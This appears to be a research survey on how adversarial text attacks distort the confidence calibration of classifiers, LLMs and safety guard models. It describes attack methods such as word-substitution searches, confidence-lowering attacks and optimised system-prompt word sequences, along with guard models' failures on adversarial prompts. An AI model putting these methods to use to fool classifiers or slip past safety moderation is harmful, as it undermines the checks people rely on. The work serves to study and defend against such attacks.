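An attacker who can't see a classifier's logits can search for adversarial edits on a similar classifier and submit the edited texts to the target. Raina and colleagues tried this against another overconfident version of DeBERTa, described below. Accuracy under PWWS was 61% when the attack used that version's own probabilities, 50% when it used texts found on standard DeBERTa, and 23% when it used rescaled logits. Withholding precise scores can therefore protect a classifier against some attackers without making its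 predictions more stable.

### A failed search in a reliability diagram

A failed search also distorts measurements of calibration. Under the ordinary PWWS attack, the extremely confident copy of DeBERTa had 99.95% mean confidence and 59% accuracy. Nearly all of its predictions fall in the top bin, so its reliability diagram would be almost a single bar at 0.59, and its ECE would be about 0.41. Standard DeBERTa had 86% confidence and 20% accuracy under the same attack, a gap of 0.66. In the diagrams, extreme confidence would appear to have improved calibration under attack.

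The rescaled attack reverses this order. It lowers the single bar in the reliability diagram to about 0.20. Raina and colleagues do not report confidence on these texts, but if it stays near 100%, ECE is about 0.80. The confidence histogram would not reveal the problem, because nearly every prediction is in the top bar with either attack.

For a fair diagram, the attack should therefore search with probabilities from rescaled logits, and the diagram should plot the deployed classifier's confidence on the finished texts. For a standard classifier, searching with or without rescaling should give nearly the same result, as it did for DeBERTa, whose accuracy under PWWS was 20.4% before rescaling and 20.5% after.

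### Overconfidence by accident

Developers can create the same illusion without meaning to. Raina and colleagues found this while adapting Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a 2023 method of adversarial training from computer vision. DDi looks for the change to the network's parameters that best reduces its errors on several attacked versions of each example. Training with DDi left DeBERTa with over 99.9% mean confidence on both clean and attacked reviews. Accuracy under the PWWS attack appeared to be 61%, but fell to 23% when the attacker rescaled the logits.

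The cause was gradient normalisation, which scales every parameter update to the same overall size before the learning rate applies. In ordinary training, updates shrink as the network comes to fit its examples. With normalisation they may stay at full size and keep pushing the logits apart, which would explain the extreme confidence. When Raina and colleagues removed this step from DDi, mean confidence on attacked reviews fell from 99.9% to 86%. When they added normalisation to training without adversarial examples, accuracy under PWWS seemed to rise to 53%, but rescaling cut it to 21%.

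| Training method, with gradient normalisation | PWWS as served | PWWS rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| PGD | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| ASCC | 64.0% | 23.5% |

PGD and ASCC, the two kinds of adversarial training based on shifted word embeddings, left confidence under attack at about 87%, but only without gradient normalisation. Without it, their accuracy is 27% and 24%, and rescaling hardly changes it, so their small advantage over standard DeBERTa is real. With normalisation, both methods appear more than twice as good.

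DDi may also have a real benefit that its usual settings hide. Raina and colleagues tried using seven steps instead of three to construct each attacked training example. Apparent accuracy fell from 61% to 40%, but accuracy under the rescaled attack rose from 23% to 31%, so a developer who compared only apparent accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier.

The high confidence that remains after ordinary adversarial training is expected, because the training objective is to raise the probability of the correct label on attacked examples, not to lower the model's confidence on attacks that still succeed.

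### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes confidence during training. Normally the training target gives the correct label a probability of 1 and the others 0. Smoothing takes a share α of that probability and spreads it equally over all K labels, so the correct label's target becomes

1 − α + α/K

In 2022, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with label smoothing at α = 0.45, which set the target probability for the correct label to 0.775 with two labels, 0.70 with three and 0.66 with four. Accuracy on clean text hardly changed. The table compares standard and smoothed BERT on attack success and mean confidence in the errors the attacks caused.

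| Dataset and attack | Success, standard | Success, smoothed | Confidence, standard | Confidence, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 96.4% | 88.9% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| SST-2, BAE | 57.1% | 53.4% | 86.9% | 68.4% |
| SST-2, SemAttack | 86.4% | 54.1% | 80.1% | 64.6% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 99.3% | 92.9% | 64.9% | 55.4% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 88.3% | 77.5% | 59.0% | 42.5% |
| SNLI, TextFooler | 96.5% | 96.2% | 68.3% | 52.6% |

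Yang and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces overconfident errors. It clearly does, but so would any method that lowered confidence on every text. They report neither ECE nor mean confidence on clean text, which would show whether smoothing is such a method.

Their figures still allow an indirect test. Suppose smoothing affects confidence only by mixing standard BERT's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the K labels, in the same proportions as the training target. A confidence c would then become 0.55c + 0.45/K. On SST-2 under TextFooler, this formula lowers 78.4% to 65.6%, and the smoothed classifier's actual figure was 63.6%. The formula gives 43.7% on AG News, where the actual figure was 42.5%, and 52.5% on SNLI, where it was 52.6%. Uniformly lower confidence therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement on these errors.

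Yang and colleagues found even clearer evidence with a white-box, gradient-based attack. On SST-2, standard BERT's errors under this attack averaged 98.8% confidence, while smoothed BERT's averaged 76.4%. The smoothed model's training target assigns 77.5% to the correct label, so the model was about as confident in these errors as it was trained to be in correct answers on clean sentences. Results were similar on Yelp and AG News, but on SNLI confidence fell further than the formula predicts.

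If the formula also holds on clean text, smoothing at 0.45 made BERT badly underconfident on that text. Its mean confidence on SST-2 could be at most 77.5%, while its accuracy was 92%. On AG News, the figures are 66% and 95%. For a service that receives mostly clean text, smoothing would then replace slight overconfidence with much larger underconfidence.

Its developers could correct this underconfidence with a temperature below 1, but that would raise confidence on the errors again. As a rough illustration, raising a confidence of 0.775 to 0.92 takes a temperature of about 0.51, which would also raise the confidence of an error from 0.636 to 0.75. That is close to standard BERT's 0.78, which would probably fall if standard BERT were also calibrated on clean text. A fair comparison would calibrate both classifiers on clean text before measuring their errors.

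### Did smoothing make attacks harder?

The drops of six or seven points in TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 and Yelp are probably genuine. Yang and colleagues do not report a rescaled attack, which would test whether the lower success rates are also illusory, but rescaling should make little difference in these two cases. Both tasks have two labels, so changing the temperature keeps the edits in the same order, and a smoothed classifier's probabilities are too far from 1 for rounding to matter.

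The check matters more for the much larger gains against SemAttack, whose success rate fell from 86% to 54% on SST-2 and from 94% to 36% on Yelp. SemAttack balances the size of its edits against the difference between logits, and smoothing shrinks that difference. An attacker might recover some of the lost successes by rescaling the logits or adjusting the balance. The results on AG News and SNLI are also less certain, because with more than two labels a new temperature can change which edit looks best.

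Low confidence alone does not explain why BERT became harder to attack. On AG News, Yang and colleagues also tried a milder α of 0.1 and a variant, adversarial label smoothing, that gives all of α to the label with the lowest predicted probability. The table shows the results under TextFooler.

| Training on AG News | Confidence on errors | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.0% | 88.3% |
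| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 55.2% | 78.4% |
| Smoothing, α = 0.45 | 42.5% | 77.5% |
| Adversarial smoothing, α = 0.45 | 32.9% | 77.7% |

The mildest smoothing lowered confidence by four points and produced almost all of the reduction in attack success. Lowering confidence by a further 22 points produced almost no further reduction. A developer who wants the extra robustness could therefore use mild smoothing and avoid most of the underconfidence on clean text.

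The benefit of smoothing also depends on the dataset and the model. On Movie Review, another set of short reviews, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell only from 92.5% to 92.0%, and against DistilBERT it rose by a percentage point. For ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, smoothing raised BAE's success rate on SST-2 from 60% to 65%. When Yang and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with smoothing and attacked it on Yelp, TextFooler succeeded on 98% of the reviews, compared with 99.6% without smoothing.

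### What recalibration cannot repair

The damage from an attack consists largely of overconfidence, which a higher temperature can reduce only partly. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, accuracy after the attack was 9.2%. Since confidence can't fall below 0.5, no temperature brings ECE below 0.5 − 0.092 = 0.408.

The table applies several temperatures to the same example, leaving the attacked texts unchanged.

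| Temperature | ECE, clean | ECE, near-boundary attack | ECE, far-boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.608 | 0.856 |
| 1.5 | 0.007 | 0.561 | 0.789 |
| 5 | 0.221 | 0.465 | 0.558 |
| Unlimited | 0.420 | 0.408 | 0.408 |

A temperature of 1.5 almost perfectly calibrates the classifier on clean text but removes less than a tenth of the calibration error under either attack. Getting close to 0.408 requires a temperature so high that confidence is nearly 0.5 on every text. The classifier is then about as badly calibrated on clean text as on attacked text, but in the opposite direction.

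Raina and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Fitting a temperature to clean reviews lowered DeBERTa's mean confidence on them to 90.4%, close to its accuracy of 89%. After this recalibration, its mean confidence on reviews attacked with PWWS was still 75.9%, while its accuracy was about 20%. Recalibration had reduced the gap on attacked reviews from 66 percentage points to about 55.

Changing the temperature also doesn't help to find the attacked texts, because with two labels it keeps all predictions in the same order of confidence, apart from rounding. A reviewer who checks the least confident 10% will see the same texts at any temperature. To do better, a method has to change how the classifier responds to the text.

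### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues tried to do this by moving the temperature from testing to training. They divided DeBERTa's logits by 200 throughout fine-tuning. This brings the label probabilities close together, so the network has to produce much larger differences between logits to fit its training labels. They removed the temperature for testing, but the large differences remained.

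Without rescaling, accuracy under PWWS was 61%, about the same as for the accidentally overconfident classifiers. Rescaling cut it to 31.5%, compared with 21.4% for the same training at the normal temperature. About three quarters of the apparent gain was therefore not real robustness, but ten points remained after rescaling. This gain came with a one-point drop in clean accuracy. Under DeepWordBug, the remaining gain was 14 points.

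Raina and colleagues suggest that the classifier becomes harder to fool because an attack has to cross a wider gap between logits, but they leave a rigorous explanation to future work. Wider gaps alone cannot be the reason, since multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change any predicted label. High-temperature training must also change the relative effects of individual words on the logits.

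The gain was smaller or absent on most other tasks. The best temperature raised accuracy under PWWS by about four points on MRPC, where the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same, and by less than three on a question-answering task. On tweets sorted by emotion, a temperature of 200 added about four points but lowered clean accuracy by seven. On AG News, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under PWWS from 43% to 38%, but when the classifier was trained on about a tenth of the articles, a temperature of 10 raised it from 42% to 50%. This suggests that the amount of training data matters, though Raina and colleagues did not find out why.

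The method's large logits almost certainly make DeBERTa extremely overconfident at the normal temperature, so anyone who uses the model's confidence must rescale it first. If confidence stayed the same, ten more correct predictions per hundred attacked texts would reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy by at most 0.10, leaving most of the gap.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

More recent work tries to make predictions less sensitive to wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, studied guard models, which classify a language model's responses as safe or unsafe. One guard model gave a 0.98 probability of being safe to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." but only 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." Their training method needs no human labels:

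1. Have a language model write several paraphrases of a response, then have it reject those that change the meaning.
2. Score each paraphrase with the guard model, and convert the scores to log-odds.
3. Choose one target for the whole set. If a few unusually high scores stretch the distribution, use a low target, such as the 25th percentile. If a few low scores stretch it, use the 75th, and otherwise about the 40th.
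4. Fine-tune a small set of added parameters so that every paraphrase scores close to the target.

The choice of target matters because a model can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score as the target, the models became more consistent partly by calling nearly everything safe, and their accuracy fell. The asymmetric target raised accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points on average.

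Pinneri and Louizos counted a flip whenever at least one paraphrase received a different label from the original response. For responses that a model had first labelled unsafe, flips became less common in all six models. In the smallest, a version of LLaMA Guard, the rate fell from 79% to 37%. For responses first labelled safe, flips became more common in five of the six, though they remained below 4%. Some flips may be correct, because the filter meant to remove paraphrases with changed meanings was imperfect. In a separate test at its default setting, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted were ones people had rated very similar.

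The same experiments confirm that temperature scaling does not prevent flips. A score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 at any temperature, and the overall flip rates were identical before and after scaling. Scaling moved many stable responses into the middle range of scores, so it appeared to reduce flips sharply when Pinneri and Louizos counted them separately for low, middle and high scores. In the middle range, the rate for the larger ShieldGemma model fell from 50% to 3%.

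Consistency training also improved calibration in four of the six models, which Pinneri and Louizos measured on an ordinary safety benchmark. They target natural variation in wording and leave adversarial attacks to future work. TextFooler tries dozens of substitutes and keeps the most damaging, whereas a paraphraser does not choose words to mislead a particular classifier. A model that changes its prediction less often between paraphrases should be harder to attack this way, but how much harder is an open question.

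Hossain and colleagues change the classifier's internal calculations without retraining it. Their 2026 method, UAT-LITE, runs BERT several times on the same text, randomly switching off some of its units, and measures how much each token's embedding varies. It then adjusts the scores that determine how much information one token takes from another:

new score = old score × exp(−λ × uncertainty)

Here λ sets the strength of the adjustment. By default, the adjustment uses the uncertainty of the token being updated, so it shrinks all the scores for that token by the same factor, which amounts to temperature scaling inside the network. A token with an unstable embedding then draws information more evenly from the rest of the text. Unlike temperature scaling at the output, the adjustment can change the predicted label.

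Over three tasks, average ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.096, or about 10%. Ordinary temperature scaling achieved a lower ECE on test data similar to the training data, and Hossain and colleagues present the two methods as complementary. These figures come from unattacked text, and a reduction of 0.01 is small compared with the gaps of 0.5 or more that attacks produce.

Testing UAT-LITE under attack would require the same care as testing an overconfident classifier. Its random runs make the probabilities vary slightly between queries, and this kind of randomness has made image classifiers seem more robust than they were. An attacker can average the results of repeated queries to get a steadier signal, so a convincing test would have to let the attack do that.

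## Attacks aimed at the confidence score

The attacks described so far try to change a classifier's label, and any change in confidence is a by-product. Even far-boundary texts, which the classifier labels confidently, get the wrong label. An attacker can instead change only the confidence and keep every label the same. Accuracy then stays the same, so monitoring it won't reveal the attack, but a system that uses confidence to choose predictions for human review may choose the wrong ones.

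### Four forms of attack

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) describes four attacks on the confidence score. The underconfidence attack lowers confidence on every input, and the overconfidence attack raises it. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence when the prediction is right and raises it when the prediction is wrong, so the attacker must know the true labels. The random confidence attack picks a random target confidence for each input, between 1/K and 1 where K is the number of labels, and moves the confidence towards it.

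The table shows how each attack would affect the invented two-label classifier from the earlier example if the attack succeeded on all 1,000 clean texts. The classifier's accuracy is 92%, and its ECE before the attack is 0.046.

| Attack | Confidence after the attack | Reliability diagram | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | just above 0.5 for every text | one bar at the left, 0.92 high, far above the diagonal | 0.42 |
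| Overconfidence | almost 1 for every text | one bar at the right, 0.92 high, just below the diagonal | 0.08 |
| Maximum miscalibration | just above 0.5 if right, almost 1 if wrong | a full-height bar at the left, a bar of zero height at the right | 0.54 |
| Random confidence | spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | five bars, all 0.92 high | 0.18 |

A maximum miscalibration attack reverses the usual relationship between confidence and accuracy, so the classifier's high-confidence predictions are always wrong. After a fully successful random attack, confidence is unrelated to accuracy, so all the bars in the reliability diagram have the same height.

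Obadinma and colleagues prove that, for a classifier with accuracy q, the maximum miscalibration attack can raise ECE to at most

1 − q/K

When an attack changes a classifier's confidence but not its predicted labels, its accuracy q stays the same. With K labels, the gap between confidence and correctness is at most 1 − 1/K for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so the calibration error is at most 1 − q/K. With two labels and 92% accuracy, this limit is 0.54, which is below the 0.608 that a near-boundary attack caused in the same example by changing labels.

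### Results on image classifiers

Obadinma and colleagues tested these attacks only on image classifiers. Their black-box version adapts an existing random search:

1. Record the predicted label and its confidence, and decide whether to raise or lower the confidence.
2. Make a small random change to the image, within a fixed limit.
3. Keep the change if the label stays the same and the score improves. When lowering confidence, the score is the difference between the two highest probabilities. When raising it, the score is 1 minus the confidence.
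4. Repeat until the score falls below 0.01, the random target is reached or the search runs out of attempts.

The table gives results for two image classifiers, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT (a transformer). On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 88.1% and ViT had 93.5%.

| Attack | ResNet-50, mean confidence | ResNet-50, ECE | ViT, mean confidence | ViT, ECE |
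|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | 0.882 | 0.064 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 0.404 | 0.572 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 0.974 | 0.043 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.616 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.471 | 0.549 |

The maximum miscalibration attack left ResNet-50 with an ECE of 0.606, far below the theoretical limit of 0.991. Mean confidence was 0.379 below accuracy, so overconfident bins must have contributed about 0.11 to the ECE and underconfident bins about 0.49. Overconfident bins can contribute at most the error rate, 0.119, so nearly all the wrong predictions must have reached almost 100% confidence. The attack fell short on the correct predictions, whose confidence still averaged about 0.44, while the limit assumes 0.01. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attempts. The stopping rule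 may also contribute, since two labels can be within 0.01 of each other while both have nearly half the probability.

The random attack gave ResNet-50 an ECE of 0.558, higher than the value of about 0.39 expected if confidence were unrelated to accuracy and spread evenly between 0.01 and 1. One possible reason is that the search overshoots its target confidence. In the published outline, it stops early only when confidence exactly equals the target, which will rarely happen.

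Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For ResNet-50 images that started near 90% confidence, the attack needed about 9 queries on average to reach 78%, but 37 to reach 99%. This is partly because the drop to 78% changes the log-odds by about 0.9, while the rise to 99% changes them by 2.4.

These attacks are also harder to detect than attacks on the label. On CIFAR-100, a detector that looks for unusual frequency patterns in an image scored 100 against ordinary black-box attacks, where 100 is perfect separation from clean images and 50 is guessing. It scored 71 against the underconfidence attack and 52 against the overconfidence attack. The best of the three detectors still scored 90 and 78, respectively.

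### When an attack lowers ECE

The overconfidence attack improved ViT's ECE from 0.064 to 0.043. ViT's mean confidence was below its accuracy before the attack, so raising confidence brought the two closer together. Obadinma and colleagues tested six combinations of network and dataset. ECE fell in all four combinations where mean confidence started below accuracy, and rose in the other two.

Emde and colleagues found a larger effect in a ResNet-50 trained on attacked photographs from ImageNet. An attack that raised confidence in the predicted label cut the network's calibration error, measured with equal-count bins, from 9.0% to 0.9%. When the attack could make larger changes, the error was 3.4%, which suggests that it had raised confidence too far.

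When an attack lowers the confidence of an overconfident classifier, ECE falls until mean confidence equals accuracy, then rises as the classifier becomes underconfident.

An attack can lower ECE and still do harm. Suppose an attack moves the classifier's confidence on every text in the earlier example to 0.92. ECE falls from 0.046 to zero, because 92% of the predictions are right. Before the attack, a person who checked the least confident 10% of the texts would have found 35 of the 80 errors. Afterwards, all the texts have the same confidence, so checking 10% of them would find about 8.

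The Brier score, an average of squared errors, does reflect the loss, rising from 0.068 to 0.074. An operator who tracks it alongside ECE therefore has a better chance of noticing such an attack, although the change is small.

### What changes when the input is text

A text attack changes whole words, so it may not be able to stop as close to the decision boundary as an image attack can. In the film-review example, an underconfidence attack would keep the first two word swaps, which lowered confidence to 0.57. It would reject the third, which changed the label, and look for a swap with a smaller effect.

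Any label-changing search that makes one edit at a time produces a text that still has its original label just before the label changes, so TextFooler would need only a new acceptance rule to stop there. How close the confidence could get to 0.5 would depend on how much each edit changed it, so the attack could probably lower confidence further on long reviews than on short sentences.

Changes in meaning are a problem here too, even though the label stays the same. Replacing "brilliant" with "decent" leaves a review favourable but weakens the praise, so a good classifier should be less confident. Someone testing a text version of these attacks would need to ask people both whether the label still applies and whether the text has become more ambiguous.

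### Confidence that language models state in words

The evidence from text concerns a different kind of confidence, the percentage a large language model gives when a user asks it to rate its confidence in its answer. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, by Obadinma and Zhu (2025), tests whether edits can lower this percentage. Each test used 200 questions from one of three datasets: MedMCQA (medical exams), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) or StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts).

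Obadinma and Zhu adapted TextFooler and TextBugger to rank words by how much deleting each one lowers the classifier's stated confidence. They also used two simpler attacks that searched for edits that lowered confidence. One made random typos, and the other randomly replaced, swapped and removed words. Unlike the image attacks, none of these text attacks had to keep the classifier's answer the same.

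The table shows average results for two of the attacks on the questions. The first row combines results from two smaller or older models, and the other rows show the checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o.

| Attack and model | Mean drop (points) | Questions affected | Drop when affected (points) | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word edits, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 42.5% | 17.6 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
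| Random word edits, Llama-3-70B | 4.7 | 32.5% | 13.2 | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| Random word edits, GPT-4o | 4.8 | 37.9% | 11.1 | 13.3% | 32.5% |
| Adapted TextBugger, Llama-3-70B | 4.2 | 27.3% | 13.7 | 13.0% | 29.5% |
| Adapted TextBugger, GPT-4o | 6.6 | 46.7% | 11.9 | 25.0% | 58.4% |

The larger models were also affected, but the average drops were small. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

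The effect on calibration depends on accuracy as well as confidence. Suppose GPT-4o answered 80% of the questions correctly (an invented figure) before the TextBugger attack. Changing a quarter of the right answers would lower accuracy by 20 percentage points, and changing 58% of the wrong ones could raise it by at most 12. Accuracy would therefore fall by at least 8 points, slightly more than confidence, and an overconfident model would become more overconfident. But Obadinma and Zhu report that their attacks caused notable underconfidence, so confidence can also fall further than accuracy. When that happens to a model that was overconfident before the attack, ECE may fall before it rises, as with the image classifiers.

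Stated confidence depends only weakly on the text. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted the most important words of a question one by one, answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even with most of the question gone. In a separate test on SST-2, they used adversarial sentences from an existing benchmark that did not target stated confidence. Accuracy fell, but confidence fell by at most 5%. Attacks that target only the label may therefore still leave a language model confidently wrong.

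### Why lower stated confidence was no safer

Obadinma and Zhu compared four ways of prompting a model for its confidence: answering directly, reasoning step by step first, giving a confidence for every step and then an overall one (multi-step prompting), and answering several times so that the results could be averaged. Multi-step prompting produced much lower confidence, which could bring an overconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy, but it also made the attacks more effective.

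On TruthfulQA, the adapted TextFooler attack lowered Llama-3-8B's mean confidence from 87.1% to 85.7% when the model answered directly, and from 61.0% to 51.8% with multi-step prompting. The attack affected 7% of questions under direct prompting and 43% under multi-step prompting, but the average drop on affected questions was similar, at 19 and 21 points. For GPT-3.5, the attack similarly affected 3.5% of questions under direct prompting and 44.5% under multi-step prompting.

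A well-calibrated model's confidence in one answer can still change by any amount when the wording changes, because calibration only requires confidence to match accuracy on average over a set of questions. The high percentages from direct prompting may be stable just because language models tend to repeat a few round numbers, and a small edit may not be enough to move a model from one number to the next. With multi-step prompting, an edit can affect the confidence in any of several steps.

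The share of questions affected can exaggerate the danger for the averaging method, whose results vary from run to run. In one test of this method on Llama-3-8B, adding random words about uncertainty to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question) lowered confidence on 88.5% of the questions, but by an average of only 1.2 points.

Obadinma and Zhu used a genetic algorithm to find one sequence of words that lowers a model's confidence on many questions when added to the system prompt. Across all tests on Llama-3-8B, the optimised words lowered mean confidence by 10.3 points, compared with 0.3 for random words. The largest average drop in a single test was 29.5 points, and every originally correct answer in that test also changed. The same method lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by only 1.6 points.

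Paraphrasing the prompt did little to protect the models, and it often changed their confidence on harmless prompts too.

### Guarantees for the worst case

An experiment measures the damage from one attack, and a better attack might do more. Emde and colleagues instead calculate how bad calibration could become under any attack that changes an image by no more than a set amount, called the radius. They measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels' colour values, which run from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.25, an attack can change each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by about one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

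The calculation starts with Gaussian smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image (100,000 in these experiments) and combines the classifier's outputs. The noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so the combined output can't change abruptly from one image to the other. Existing methods use this to guarantee, with high statistical confidence, that each image's predicted label will not change within a certain radius and that its confidence score will stay between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

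The worst Brier score follows directly. Since the labels are fixed, the attacker does most damage by lowering confidence to l on every right prediction and raising it to u on every wrong one:

worst Brier score = (1/N) × [Σ over right predictions of (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong predictions of u²]

Giving each right prediction its lowest possible confidence and each wrong one its highest yields the exact maximum Brier score for the given intervals. ECE is harder to bound because gaps within a bin can cancel. Suppose there are two predictions, a right one with confidence between 0.62 and 0.75 and a wrong one with confidence between 0.50 and 0.68. The Brier score is worst at 0.62 and 0.68. With bins of width 0.1, both fall in the same bin, which has a mean confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.50, so ECE is 0.15. Lowering the wrong prediction's confidence to 0.60 moves it to a separate bin. The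 gaps are then 0.38 and 0.60, so ECE rises to 0.49 even though the Brier score improves.

Emde and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a choice of bins. Each prediction goes into exactly one bin that overlaps its interval, and its confidence must lie within both the interval and the bin. A numerical solver searches for the combination with the highest ECE. It found ECE values up to about 0.2 higher than those found by a method that follows the gradient of a smooth version of ECE.

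The solver's answer is still only an approximate guarantee, because the solver may miss the worst combination and the true maximum for the intervals can be higher. The result can also be too pessimistic, since the intervals may include confidences that no permitted image would produce.

The next table gives results for CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images whose prediction is correct and provably cannot change. The last column shows the best result after extra training on images altered to damage calibration. The figures come from the best-calibrated models among those with nearly the highest certified accuracy at each radius.

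| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst Brier score | Worst ECE (approximate) | Worst ECE after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.109 | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.289 | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.363 | 0.564 | 0.471 |

The limit is useful at the smallest radius, but at 0.50 and above it is too loose to rule out severe miscalibration. It also covers only images whose label provably can't change at that radius. This excludes the most vulnerable images, so ECE on the whole test set could be worse. Extra training helped mainly at the larger radii, and on ImageNet the improvement was only one or two percentage points.

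### What a guarantee for text would need

These guarantees do not transfer directly to word substitutions, because adding noise to a photograph changes it slightly, whereas using a synonym puts a different word in the text. One could draw a radius around a word's embedding, but it might exclude some ordinary synonyms, and most points inside it would not correspond to any word.

A guarantee for text would instead start from a list of permitted substitutes for each word and a limit on how many words an attacker may replace. The next step would be to prove that no permitted combination of substitutions changes the label, and to find the lowest and highest confidence these combinations can produce. The last stage could stay the same, because the Brier score and ECE calculations use only the confidence intervals and whether each prediction is right.

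For short texts, a computer could find the intervals by trying every combination of substitutes. A sentence with ten replaceable words and five substitutes for each has 16,176 versions, including the original, if the attacker can change at most three words. If the attacker can change all ten, there are about 60 million. A long review has far too many versions to check, so longer texts need a mathematical bound on confidence. People would also need to check the lists of substitutes, because a guarantee that the predicted label stays the same is unhelpful when an edit changes the correct one.

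## Tests of large language models used as classifiers

A large language model can classify a text without any training on labelled examples. The user puts the text in a prompt, asks a question about it and lists the possible answers. Developers also fine-tune language models for a single classification task. Guard models, for example, label a chatbot's incoming and outgoing messages as safe or unsafe.

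Three studies measured the calibration of large language models used as classifiers on altered texts. None used a search like TextFooler's, which tries edits on the classifier under test, so their results add to those of the attack experiments but are not directly comparable with them.

### From label tokens to class probabilities

A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and uses these logits to choose the next token. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) turn a guard model into an ordinary classifier by applying the softmax only to the logits of the tokens that stand for labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

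A softmax over only the label tokens ignores the probability a model gives to every other token. Suppose a model gives "safe" a probability of 0.60, "unsafe" 0.03 and all other tokens together 0.37 (invented numbers). The softmax over the two labels raises the probability of "safe" to 0.60 / 0.63, or 0.95.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, calculated confidence both over the label tokens alone and with other tokens included. Their main calibration results differed by at most about 0.05 between the two methods. When other tokens are included, however, confidence can fall below 1 divided by the number of labels.

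The choice of label tokens can matter much more. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, asked Google's Gemma4-8B how pairs of sentences were related. When the model answered with the letter A, B or C, its accuracy was 69% and its ECE was 0.286. When it wrote out a probability for each answer instead, its accuracy was 85% and its ECE was 0.045. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts, the letters gave the lower ECE, 0.144 against 0.378. Delaunay attributes the earlier poor result with letters to the model's bias towards particular letters. Singh and colleagues guarded against this bias by randomly choosing, for each article, whether A meant "real" or "fake".

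A number that a service calls "confidence" may also be something else. Delaunay tested decision models, language models that return a probability for each permitted answer in a single step, without generating text. The four smaller ones also return a "confidence" score, which Delaunay found to be

1 − H / ln K

where H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and K is the number of labels. With two labels, a top probability of 0.90 gives a score of only 0.53. If a well-calibrated model's reliability diagram used this score, the model would look badly underconfident. Delaunay therefore measured calibration with the highest probability, as the studies of smaller classifiers do.

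### Texts altered in advance

All three studies fixed their altered texts, or the rules for making them, without querying the classifier. Liu and colleagues gave every guard model the same adversarial prompts, which other researchers had assembled to test chatbots. Singh and colleagues used news articles that another language model had already rewritten. Delaunay inserted typos according to preset rules.

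Because these tests use fixed texts rather than a search that stops when the label changes, there is no reason for the errors to cluster near the decision boundary. In the 2024 experiments with DeBERTa, extreme confidence protected the classifier by keeping the attacker from finding useful edits, which cannot happen here. However, the tests measure only the damage from those fixed texts, and an attacker who adapts to the classifier could do more.

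### Guard models on adversarial prompts

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. Six of the models could label users' prompts, and all nine could label chatbots' responses. On ordinary benchmarks, the lowest average ECE was 0.144 for prompts, from WildGuard, and 0.114 for responses, from MD-Judge.

Confidence histograms for a set of 1,725 prompts show that Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. Aegis-Guard-Permissive spread its predictions more widely, though its tallest bars were also above 90%. Despite its high confidence, Llama-Guard missed 61% of the unsafe prompts in this set, while wrongly flagging 2% of the safe ones.

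The adversarial set contains 602 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark for testing whether AI systems resist harmful requests. The table compares ECE on these prompts with ECE on 239 plain harmful requests from the same benchmark. The last three columns cover two attempts at repair, explained below.

| Guard model | ECE, plain | ECE, adversarial | Adversarial, temperature scaling | Adversarial, contextual calibration | Probability of "safe" for a blank prompt |
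|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.681 | 0.693 | 0.656 | 0.587 | 0.755 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.303 | 0.596 | 0.576 | 0.350 | 0.989 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.088 | 0.462 | 0.445 | 0.363 | 0.905 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.505 | 0.404 | 0.408 | 0.545 | 0.294 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.594 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.525 | 0.531 |
| WildGuard | 0.063 | 0.349 | 0.343 | 0.262 | 0.995 |

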